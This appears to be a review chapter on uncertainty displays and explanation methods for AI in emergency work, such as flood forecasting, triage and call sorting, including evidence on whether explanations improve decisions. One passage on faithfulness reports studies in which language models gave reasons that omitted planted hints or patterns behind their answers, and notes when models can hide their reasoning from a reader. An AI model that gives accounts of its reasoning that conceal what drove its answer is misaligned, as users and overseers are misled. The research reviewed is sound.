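Lee and Byon's *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Facilitated Decision Support System for Emergency Call Takers* describes an indicator for police calls that shows uncertainty through a list of candidate incidents instead of a number. Software transcribes the caller's words in real time, and a model predicts the type of incident. The model's uncertainty determines which candidates appear on the screen and how many. For example, the list might contain one candidate after a clear report of a burglary, but four if the caller whispers little more than an address.

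The idea is similar to the prediction sets of conformal prediction. A call taker who sees "domestic violence" and "medical emergency" together has an obvious next question to ask, which "domestic violence, 55%" does not suggest as directly. Lee and Byon worry that a wrong prediction from an unclear call could mislead the call taker and delay the response, whereas a list leaves the alternatives open.

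Lee and Byon evaluated the system on actual reports to the 112 police emergency line, but did not study how it affects call takers' decisions. Researchers can use past reports to measure how often the list includes the correct incident and how long the lists are, but not whether call takers ask better questions, pick the first item out of habit or lose time reading. To test these effects, researchers would need to have call takers handle the same calls with a single prediction, with the variable list and with no AI help, and measure errors and time to dispatch. Without such a test, the display is a plausible design, but there is no evidence that it benefits callers.

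### Does uncertainty confuse people or delay action?

Many people who work in emergencies would rather not see uncertainty. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm track did not help him. LeClerc quotes him as saying, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Some forecasters also want to reduce probabilities to a single answer because they fear confusing the public.

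Rollwagen and colleagues found clear signs of confusion when they tested a staffing forecast on 16 hospital employees, 12 of whom were ward managers or their deputies. The forecast appeared as a line, with or without a shaded band showing the model's range of possible values. An information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants scored only 0.38 out of 1 when asked to name the days with the lowest uncertainty, and 0.31 for the days with the highest. With a further version that added a comparison of past forecasts with actual outcomes, the scores were 0.28 and 0.50. Participants also felt less confident in their decisions with the band (3.9 out of 7) than without it (5.0).

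But their decisions hardly changed. They identified the days that needed action almost perfectly with or without the band, scoring 0.94 and 0.96. The interface already highlighted those days in a separate panel, so the band could not have improved their scores much, and participants had little reason to study it. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can misread a standard band even when an explanation is one click away, but not that the misreading leads to worse decisions. It was also a small study of shift planning, which is very different from an emergency.

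Some evidence suggests that showing uncertainty slows decisions, but whether the delay does harm depends on the time available. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of 17 lay people who decided more deliberately when a system showed its uncertainty, and who then relied on it less uncritically. An extra minute of thought does no harm when a flood is forecast two days ahead, but it could be fatal when someone has stopped breathing. Most of the experiments in this section measured which option people chose, not how long they took, so they provide little evidence about whether delay does harm in triage or emergency calls.

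People still allow for uncertainty when a forecast leaves it out. In the salting game, students who saw only a temperature most often reported a cut-off of 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they were evidently guessing at how much error to allow for. In several surveys by Ripberger and colleagues, large majorities likewise assumed that a single-answer forecast might be wrong. An officer who receives "no flood expected" will also apply a private margin of doubt, which may have little to do with the actual risk.

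Firm instructions are also less effective than their supporters hope. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death". In New York's most exposed zone, only a third of the people interviewed after Hurricane Sandy said they had left. A simple instruction is therefore not always enough, but a probability might not have persuaded these people either, since people stay for many reasons, including money, transport and pets.

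False alarms add to the problem. A town that correctly acts on a 20% chance of flooding will act for nothing four times out of five, and residents may stop listening. PreventionWeb summarises a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms reduced people's willingness to follow weather warnings, and warnings worked best when they included a probability. This makes sense because a dry day looks like a mistake after "a flood is coming", but not after "there is a 20% chance of a flood, and we advise you to move your car".

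When people have hours to decide, the most promising display combines the advice, the probability and the threshold: "Put up the barriers now. The chance of flooding by 6 p.m. is 20%, and at this site acting is worthwhile above 10%." Students in the salting game ignored advice given alone, and set their own thresholds too high when they were given only a probability. The combined message addresses both problems, but only if the 20% is well calibrated and someone has worked out the 10% beforehand. A call taker with seconds to decide cannot weigh any of this, so the threshold has to be built into the alarm. The agency must then choose it in advance, which means deciding how many unnecessary ambulances it will send to avoid missing one cardiac arrest.

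## What kinds of explanation emergency systems give

An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output. Without one, an officer who sees a 70% chance of flooding may not know what the forecast is based on. The officer should discount a forecast based mainly on a river gauge that jammed in the night, but has good reason to act on one based on heavy rain that the radar also shows. Developers can generate explanations in several ways.

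Users can ask different things of an explanation. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, describe a scheme with six questions: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else. Developers also have to choose between explaining one output and explaining the model in general. Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues (2024), in *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management*, use earthquake detection as an example. A user who wants to know why the system reported a particular earthquake needs a "local" explanation, while one who wants to know why it repeatedly fails needs a "global" explanation.

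### Scores for the influence of each input

A common way to explain a model that takes a list of measurements is to give each input a score. Suppose a flood model uses forecast rain, river level and soil moisture. It gives the average chance of flooding, 10%, when it has no information about the day, and 70% when it has all three inputs. The scores must divide the extra 60 percentage points among the three inputs.

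An input's effect depends on which other inputs the model already has. In this model, wet soil alone adds nothing, but it adds 20 points once the model has heavy rain as an input, because soaked ground can't absorb the rain. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

| Order in which inputs are added | Rain | River level | Soil moisture |
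|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, river, soil | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rain, soil, river | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| River, rain, soil | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| River, soil, rain | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Soil, rain, river | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Soil, river, rain | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 15 | 10 |

In general, for n inputs, the score of input i is

φ_i = Σ_A [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of inputs that leaves out i, where |A| is the number of inputs in A and v(A) is the model's forecast from only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in A come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the forecast and the average, here 35 + 15 + 10 = 60.

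These scores show which inputs pushed the forecast up or down, and by how much, but they are easy to over-read. Without the wet soil, the forecast would be 50%, the figure that rain and river level alone give, but an officer who sees 10 points for soil might suppose it would be 60%. The scores also don't measure causes in the world. Rain raises rivers, so part of the river level's score arguably belongs to the rain, but the formula doesn't account for this.

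The calculation involves choices that users rarely see. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other days. This can produce combinations that never occur, such as a river in flood after a month without rain, and the model's output for them may mean little. The number of sets of inputs also doubles with each added input, from eight sets for three inputs to more than a billion for thirty, so for most models the software estimates the scores from a sample.

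Landslide researchers have used similar contribution scores for some years. Dahal and Lombardo (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in geoscience*, trained a network on landslides that the 2015 Gorkha earthquake set off in Nepal and explained its probabilities for individual areas of the map. A planner can then see whether steepness or shaking contributed most to the probability for a given slope, but not whether the model is right about that slope.

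### Heat maps over images

An image has too many pixels for a list of scores, so the software colours the image instead. The simplest version measures how much the score for "destroyed" would change if each pixel changed slightly. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works on the last layers of the network, where each of several hundred internal maps A_k responds to some learned pattern. The software weights each map by w_k, the average effect of that map on the score for the class, and keeps the positive part of the total:

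heat = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A_k)

On a satellite image of a damaged street, a heat map might highlight a collapsed roof, or it might highlight a shadow next to an intact one. A highlighted shadow would be a good reason to look again. Heat maps can also show that a model has learned the wrong thing. SAPEA describes chest-scan models from the COVID-19 pandemic whose positive cases came from one setting and negative cases from another. Such a model can score well by recognising the hospital rather than the disease, and a heat map that highlights a label in the corner of the scan would reveal this.

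A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the roof is highlighted, the model may have responded to missing tiles, a blue tarpaulin or the roof's colour. The maps are also coarse. A typical network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 before the last step, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, each cell is 16 metres wide, about the size of a house, so a Grad-CAM map at this scale can hardly separate a roof from the debris beside it.

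According to *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024), weather forecasters also often rely on the importance of individual inputs or pixels to interpret AI forecasts. Damage mapping seems to be further behind. SAPEA lists satellite damage assessment among the crisis tools that do not yet fully meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. One gap it finds across these tools is that many models are black boxes that outsiders can hardly audit.

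In call sorting, the equivalent of a heat map is a transcript with the influential words highlighted. A call taker could see at once that the system had misheard "now breathing" as "not breathing". The display by Lee and Byon for Korean police calls instead lists candidate incidents, which shows what else the call might be but not which words suggested each candidate.

### Past cases and counterfactuals

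People who work in emergencies often reason from cases they remember, and software can supply more of them. A network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. For a building that is hard to assess, the screen might show five earlier buildings with the survey crew's verdict on each. The user can then see what the building resembles and how those cases turned out, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. Two buildings with similar numbers may also differ in the one respect that an engineer would care about.

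*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that compares a storm with past storms as a group. It runs on top of the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental US model that forecasts thunderstorms over the next few hours, and gives the probability that a storm will produce a tornado, large hail or severe wind. A forecaster can click on the storm to see five of the tool's inputs, each marked against the range of values in past storms that produced that hazard. If the rotation in today's storm is stronger than in nearly all of those, the forecaster can see why a high probability is at least reasonable.

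But the five inputs are the same for every storm. The developers picked them in advance for each hazard, using several ranking methods and their own expertise, and showed the same five for two kinds of model. The display is therefore partly a global explanation. If another input raised the probability for today's storm, the display will not show it. Participants in a 2022 trial told Flora and colleagues that the display helped them understand how inputs related to outputs but added to their workload.

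A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The software searches for an alternative x′ that is as close as possible to the actual case x:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to the model giving a different answer for x′

For a town that acts above a 10% chance of flooding, the explanation might read, "With 25 mm less rain, the forecast would have been below your threshold." That is useful if the rain forecast is itself uncertain by 30 mm. In call sorting, it might read, "This would not have been a suspected cardiac arrest if the caller had said the patient was breathing normally." The call taker can then see that the next question should be whether the patient is breathing normally.

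Many different input changes would usually alter a forecast, and the one a counterfactual explanation shows depends on how the developer measures distance. A search without constraints may also propose an impossible change, such as a lower river an hour later with the same rain. The explanation describes only the model, so lowering a gauge reading would change the forecast but would not reduce flooding in the town. Documented emergency tools with counterfactuals are hard to find. SAPEA lists them as a feature for early-warning displays that still needs research.

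### Models simple enough to read

A simple enough model can be understood without a separate explanation method. For example, a decision tree might issue a warning if forecast rain exceeds 80 mm and the river is above three metres. A duty officer can follow those two steps, see which threshold today's case only just exceeded, and object that the three-metre mark predates the new embankment. Kuglitsch and colleagues advise developers of disaster tools to prefer models like this and to add explanation methods only when a problem requires something more complex. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes* (2023) also encourages a commitment to interpretable models, and recommends that interpretation focus on causes rather than associations. Both publications offer expert recommendations, and neither reports a test with users.

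A readable model can still be wrong. SAPEA describes a comparison of two ways to rank communes in Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. One is INFORM, an index built from a modest number of indicators chosen on the basis of theory. The other derives the ranking statistically from the data. From the same datasets, the two methods produced starkly different rankings, and many of the communes that INFORM placed among the most vulnerable were among the least vulnerable in the other. INFORM has the advantage that an aid official can trace a commune's rank back to the indicators and argue about them. But there is no objective measure of vulnerability to check either ranking against, so INFORM's readability does not show that its ranking is more accurate.

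Some tasks, such as forecasting global weather or interpreting satellite images, are too complex for a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Developers sometimes train a simple "surrogate" tree to imitate the complex model, and *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* mentions this as an aid to forecasters. How often the two models agree can be a very misleading test of the surrogate when events are rare. If the complex model predicts a flood on 2% of days, a tree that never predicts one agrees with it on 98% of days but explains nothing about floods.

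### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences and respond to follow-up questions, which makes its explanations easier to read than any other kind. Some models write out steps before they answer, and others produce a justification afterwards if the user asks for one. In both cases, nothing checks the text against the computation that produced the answer, and the same is true of a stated confidence level.

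*Pixels and Predictions* (2024) tried an early version of this in severe weather, asking OpenAI's GPT-4V to interpret weather charts and describe the hazards in language suited to the audience. In triage, a model might write, "Urgent, because the patient is over 60 and reports chest pain that spreads to the arm." A nurse can check both facts against the call, which is perhaps the main value of such an explanation. It gives reasons that would justify the category, but it doesn't show whether age and chest pain actually led the model to choose it.

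### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it gives users a reason to accept an answer that the model reached in some other way. One of the schemes that Zhang and colleagues review treats fidelity as a property of the explanation and satisfaction as a property of the user. Asking nurses whether they like an explanation therefore can't establish that it is faithful.

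The most direct test of a heat map is to cover the highlighted part of the image with a grey square. If this lowers the probability of "destroyed" from 90% to 30%, while covering a random patch of the same size lowers it only to 88%, the highlighted part evidently mattered. However, a grey square on a roof is unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may cause part of the drop.

Another test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. This removes what the network learned about damage, so its heat map should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that randomising the upper layers barely changed the maps from some popular methods, which were largely tracing edges in the image. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test.

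A third approach is to build an artificial task for which researchers already know the right explanation. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) did this for networks used in geoscience. Some explanation methods could not show whether a region pushed the output up or down. Others gave no importance to inputs with a value of zero. This would be a serious fault in a flood model, because a rain gauge reading of zero is among the best evidence that no flood is coming.

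These results are several years old, but the problem remains. *WP-MIP* (2026), which describes a project to compare AI and physics-based weather models, says that the nonlinearity of the atmosphere limits explanation methods borrowed from other fields. It describes mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of a network, as more promising, and cites work that has located the internal representations of specific weather patterns. This could eventually give more faithful explanations, but locating these representations is not yet enough to explain a particular forecast to a duty officer.

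Researchers test a language model's explanations by planting a clue in the prompt and checking whether the explanations mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, ran a similar test on newer models that reason at length before answering, this time putting a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

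Better models have replaced both models, and none of these tests used emergency cases, but something similar could happen in triage. A model could copy the category that an ambulance crew suggested in the case file, but cite only symptoms in its written reasons. The nurse would then mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found, however, that a model has much more trouble hiding its reasoning from a reader when the task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. A long calculation of how many ambulances can reach a town by nightfall may therefore be a fairly trustworthy account of how the model reached its answer. Sorting a call into one of five categories probably requires no written steps, so the reasons the model gives for its choice deserve less confidence.

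### What forecasters want to know

Developers started most of these methods from what they could compute. Far fewer researchers have asked professional users what they need. In *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) note the lack of evidence on US forecasters in particular. Their group belongs to AI2ES, an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation to study trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography.

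For the institute's most detailed study on this point, *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters for about an hour and a half each. Nine looked at a prototype that predicted storm type, and seven at one that predicted severe hail. Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent storm that was hard to forecast and rated 20 features of forecast guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for training and once for operational use.

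At least half of the forecasters called seven features essential in both settings: comparing the guidance with observations, comparing it with other guidance, knowing how it fails, knowing how well it has performed, knowing what the inputs are, seeing the input values behind a particular output, and interacting with the product. The list of 20 features also included the weight of each input, and rankings or heat maps of what the model treated as most important. Developers supply these two kinds of explanation most often, but Cains and colleagues do not name either among the features that at least half of the forecasters called essential.

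All 16 forecasters considered it essential or useful to learn during training why the guidance works or fails. But one of them wanted that material before the season and "not necessarily" on the day of a severe event, and others said they had no time to examine how a product worked when storms were developing fast. The main exception was when the guidance was surprising. One forecaster wanted to look up the inputs at a spot where the prototype showed an unexpected likely supercell (a long-lived rotating storm). A local explanation that opens on request would serve this need better than one that is always on the screen.

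Information about past performance made the guidance seem more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters. Information about who developed it did the same for 11, so trust can rise for reasons unrelated to whether today's forecast is right. The interviews, held in 2021 and 2022, used a small sample and unfamiliar prototypes. They recorded what forecasters said they wanted, which could differ from what they would use during an outbreak.

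A Korean project independently produced a similar list. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) describes sixteen online meetings between the system's developers and NIMS, the country's meteorological research institute, about a model that predicts rain up to about six hours ahead. The forecasters asked how the model performs in different types of rainfall, how reliable it is at a given place, and which early signs in the data pointed to a growing storm cell. The last question is a request for an explanation in the usual sense, but it has a practical purpose, because the early signs show forecasters where to watch more closely.

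### Provenance and information a team can act on

The wish to see the input values behind an output is close to a request for provenance, a record of which source data the output came from. Provenance is easy to confuse with explanation. Suppose the flood model gives 70%, and a perfectly faithful explanation attributes most of that to the river level. If the gauge jammed at 3.4 metres overnight, the explanation is still correct, because the model did rely on that number. Only the provenance record, with the gauge's name and the time its reading last changed, would reveal the fault. A complete list of sources, however, does not show how the model weighed them.

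Provenance is also easier to check. Anyone can open the gauge record, whereas testing the faithfulness of a heat map takes a researcher with access to the model. SAPEA recommends versioned datasets, persistent identifiers and logs that link outputs to inputs, and considers them critical after an incident, when investigators need to reconstruct what data the system had. The disaster system Climate RADAR applies the idea to text written by a language model by tagging each recommendation with its data sources. However, a tag can link to a genuine flood bulletin that does not support the sentence next to it.

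SAPEA argues that response teams need information they can use immediately more than generic explanations. It says users become overconfident because they don't know whether the model suits the task, how uncertain the output is, or whether they can adapt or reverse the suggested action, not because they lack explanations. It therefore asks for uncertainty bands, provenance, plain statements of what a system can do, and guidance on when not to use it.

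This is an expert judgement, and SAPEA cites no trial in which response teams did better with such information than with explanations. The American interviews support it in part, because forecasters put failure modes and past performance ahead of input weights. But the two kinds of information overlap more than SAPEA's wording suggests, because some explanations also help a team decide what to do. A team can't act on a ranked list of inputs that looks much the same for every storm, but if an explanation identifies the one doubtful reading behind an alarm, the team can check the gauge it came from.

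## Whether explanations improve decisions

People who get an answer and an explanation from an AI system usually decide better than people who work alone. The answer may account for the whole gain, so this comparison doesn't show that the explanation helped. In a fair test, two groups get the same cases and the same AI answers, but only one group gets the explanations.

Even a fair test can mislead if it counts only how many cases people get right. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, and is right on 80. Users who agree with it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, get 68 cases right. If explanations make the AI more convincing and raise agreement to 90% in both cases, users get 74 right but catch only 2 of its 20 errors instead of 4.

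| How users respond | Right answers followed (of 80) | Errors caught (of 20) | Cases right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree 80% of the time, regardless | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Agree 90% of the time, regardless | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Agree with 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 72 | 10 | 82 |

If the AI is right with probability q, and users agree with it at a rate a that doesn't depend on whether it is right, the share of cases they get right is

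q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

The score rises with a, the rate at which users agree with the AI, whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so an explanation can raise the score without improving anyone's judgement. Users could get 80 cases right by copying the AI without reading anything. To beat 80, they have to agree with the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In the table, users who do this agree with the AI 82 times, only slightly more often than the users who get 68 cases right, but they get 82 right.

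In an emergency, a higher accuracy score can mean a worse result. When agreement with the AI rises from 80% to 90%, users accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 cases. Suppose that rejecting the eight right answers would have sent unnecessary ambulances, and that accepting the two wrong ones means missing cardiac arrests. The agency is then worse off if a missed arrest is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, which it surely is.

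### Results from pooled experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If users' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

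Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how the work is divided and whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

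It mattered a great deal whether people or the AI were better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, an experienced nurse may catch more of an AI system's errors than a novice, with or without explanations.

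This evidence about explanations is indirect, though, because it compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Nearly all the variation in the results (97.7%) reflected something other than sampling error, so a modest effect of explanations could easily have gone undetected.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reviews 27 articles reporting experiments on classification tasks. In each experiment, some participants received explanations and others did not, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one condition to the other. People who had an AI system's answer and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had only the AI's answer was 0.09 standard deviations.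 If users' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one extra correct decision in 100.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, using a standard tool for randomised trials. Common problems were unclear methods of assigning people to groups, exclusion of participants after assignment, and no analysis plan fixed in advance. The reported benefit of explanations was larger in the weaker studies. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The "low risk" label was fairly generous, since Haag gave it to studies whose only fault was the lack of a preset analysis plan.

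*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had already reached a similar figure from only nine articles, some of which Haag also used.

| Explanation compared with AI answer alone | Standardised difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
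| Haag, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Haag, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The best estimate of the average benefit is close to zero, and tripling the number of articles has hardly changed it. Explanations could still improve decisions in some settings and worsen them in others. From their small sample, Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study might lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and a large benefit. Haag found less variation, and most of it came from five unusual comparisons.

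The type of explanation did not account for the differences. Haag's estimates were 0.11 for scores and heat maps that show the influence of each input, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These estimates did not differ significantly. An agency therefore has little reason to expect a better result from changing the type of explanation alone. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more, which is plausible but can't be tested with the pooled data.

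These figures cover only accuracy, not decision time or whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. In some of the experiments, the people without explanations also saw the AI's confidence, so Haag's comparison is partly between explanations and uncertainty indicators.

### How explanations change what people accept

Several experiments suggest that people respond to explanations by trusting right and wrong answers alike, so an average effect near zero may not mean that people ignore the explanations.

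In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI system about as accurate as they were, so each could correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

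Bansal and colleagues also noticed that earlier experiments had found a benefit from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both people alone and the human-AI team. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to raise their score, as in the example of 100 cases. The earlier gains may therefore have come from persuasion rather than better judgement.

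One remedy is to give reasons for both possible answers, to make explanations less one-sided. Bansal's team tried this, and also a version that switched between one-sided and two-sided explanations. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the review tasks and found that two-sided explanations made no difference to accuracy on book reviews and lowered it by about two percentage points on beer reviews. None of the four kinds of explanation they examined raised accuracy by more than about one point.

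Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a fluent argument for any answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such arguments in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the student or person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw only these, and the others also saw an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the instructions.

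No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall as persuasion increased. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion raised agreement less, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. A plain explanation can be at least as effective as an openly persuasive one at getting people to accept an answer, and users have less reason to be suspicious of it.

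Only 30% of the people who saw predictions without explanations were more accurate than the AI. The figure was 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive styles, but these differences could be due to chance. The explanations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer a current model. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models and expect similar results because the text was similar, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

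People may also react to an explanation without reading much of it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation that came with it. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction, which 87% of the people tested missed. But that case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on.

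People took about twice as long to decide when the AI disagreed with them. Longer explanations were more convincing, and the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, although this estimate is very imprecise. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the written explanation switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). People with AI experience switched in 37% and 51% of these cases, so they were better at telling bad advice from good but also rejected about half of the corrections they needed. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and some of these groups must have been small.

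In one study, adding an explanation to an AI prediction did not significantly improve neurosurgeons' accuracy, although professionals might be expected to do better because they can tell whether an explanation makes medical or technical sense. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The heat map's gain was not statistically significant and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. Practice could also explain it, because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

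The same review describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations scored higher than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These measures don't show whether anyone made a better decision. A high trust score may even be a bad sign if the explanation also increases trust in wrong answers.

Some experiments could not have detected this harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only on cases where the AI's advice was correct, and acknowledges that incorrect advice could impair performance. If the AI is right on all 100 cases, raising agreement with it from 80% to 90% raises accuracy by the same amount, and users have no AI errors to catch. Before relying on a claim that explanations improve accuracy, an agency should check how often the AI in the study was wrong.

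### When an explanation tells users something new

Explanations are more likely to improve decisions when they give users information they lack. Highlighting the word "wonderful" in a positive book review adds nothing, because readers can recognise that the review is positive without help. An explanation could be more useful to a duty officer who does not know that a flood forecast depends on a single doubtful gauge.

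Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a method for estimating how much an explanation could help before anyone uses it. A user sees some information v, takes an action a, and gets a payoff u that depends on the action and on the true state of the world s. The best average payoff that the information allows is

R(v) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

R(v) is the average payoff to an ideal user who, for each possible v, works out how likely each state is and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A user with no information about individual cases can only choose the action that is best on average, which gives a payoff of R(0). The value of the information is R(v) − R(0).

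An explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal user who already sees the whole case and the AI's answer. Software computes the explanation from that case and answer, so it adds no information about the true state. An explanation may still help real users notice or use something they would otherwise miss. Its practical value depends on how much they miss.

Guo and colleagues look at the decisions people make without the explanation and calculate R(h), the best payoff an ideal user could get from knowing only those decisions. The gap between R(v) and R(h) measures the useful information that people have not yet used. Suppose always answering "not urgent" would be right for 60% of calls, and perfect use of everything the caller says would be right for 90%. An explanation could then add up to about 5 percentage points if call takers' own judgements already support 85% accuracy, or 25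 if they support only 65%.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to Bansal's review tasks and to an older experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In the review tasks, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements had missed, which fits the lack of any real benefit. People were poor at spotting deception without help, and explanations raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points when shown as heat maps over the words and by 8 when shown as similar past reviews.

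This supports the idea that explanations help most where people do badly without them, but it is weaker evidence that the content of the explanations is the reason. A third group in the deception experiment saw heat maps that highlighted words at random, and their accuracy rose by 7 points. The 95% intervals for real and random heat maps overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so the real ones may have added little. Random highlighting cannot show which words influenced the AI, but it may have made people read more carefully, or made the AI look more credible so that they followed it more often. If the AI was much more accurate than the participants, following it more often would raise their accuracy without improving their judgement.

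The analysis also explained results that were already known. To show that the method can predict a benefit, researchers would have to estimate the gap for a new task and publish the estimate before running the experiment. An agency could do a small version of this by asking a few call takers to judge past calls without explanations. If they already use nearly all the information in the calls, there is little point in building an explanation feature.

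Guo and colleagues also tried the method on the decision whether to carry out a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. No doctors took part, and the team simulated their decisions from written radiology reports. The records and images contained a good deal of useful information that these decisions did not reflect, but explanations using heat-map-style scores, similar patients or counterfactual patients each supplied very little of it. Because the decisions were simulated, the study demonstrates the method but does not establish anything about clinicians.

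Laboratory tasks may underestimate how much explanations can help in some emergency systems. Participants usually see the whole case, such as the full text of a review or a table of facts about a student. An emergency manager who receives a flood probability does not see the hundreds of measurements behind it. An explanation that identifies the gauge or the rain forecast behind a warning would give that manager new information, so the argument that explanations are redundant for an ideal user would not apply. A call taker who hears the caller speak is much more like a laboratory participant, except when the software has misheard a word.

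General information about the AI can help too. Guo and colleagues point out that a plain statement of the AI's accuracy may be more useful than a detailed explanation if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge. For a triage nurse who can see the patient, a warning that the system is often wrong about children could be more useful than a list of the symptoms it considered.

### Explanations with feedback on outcomes

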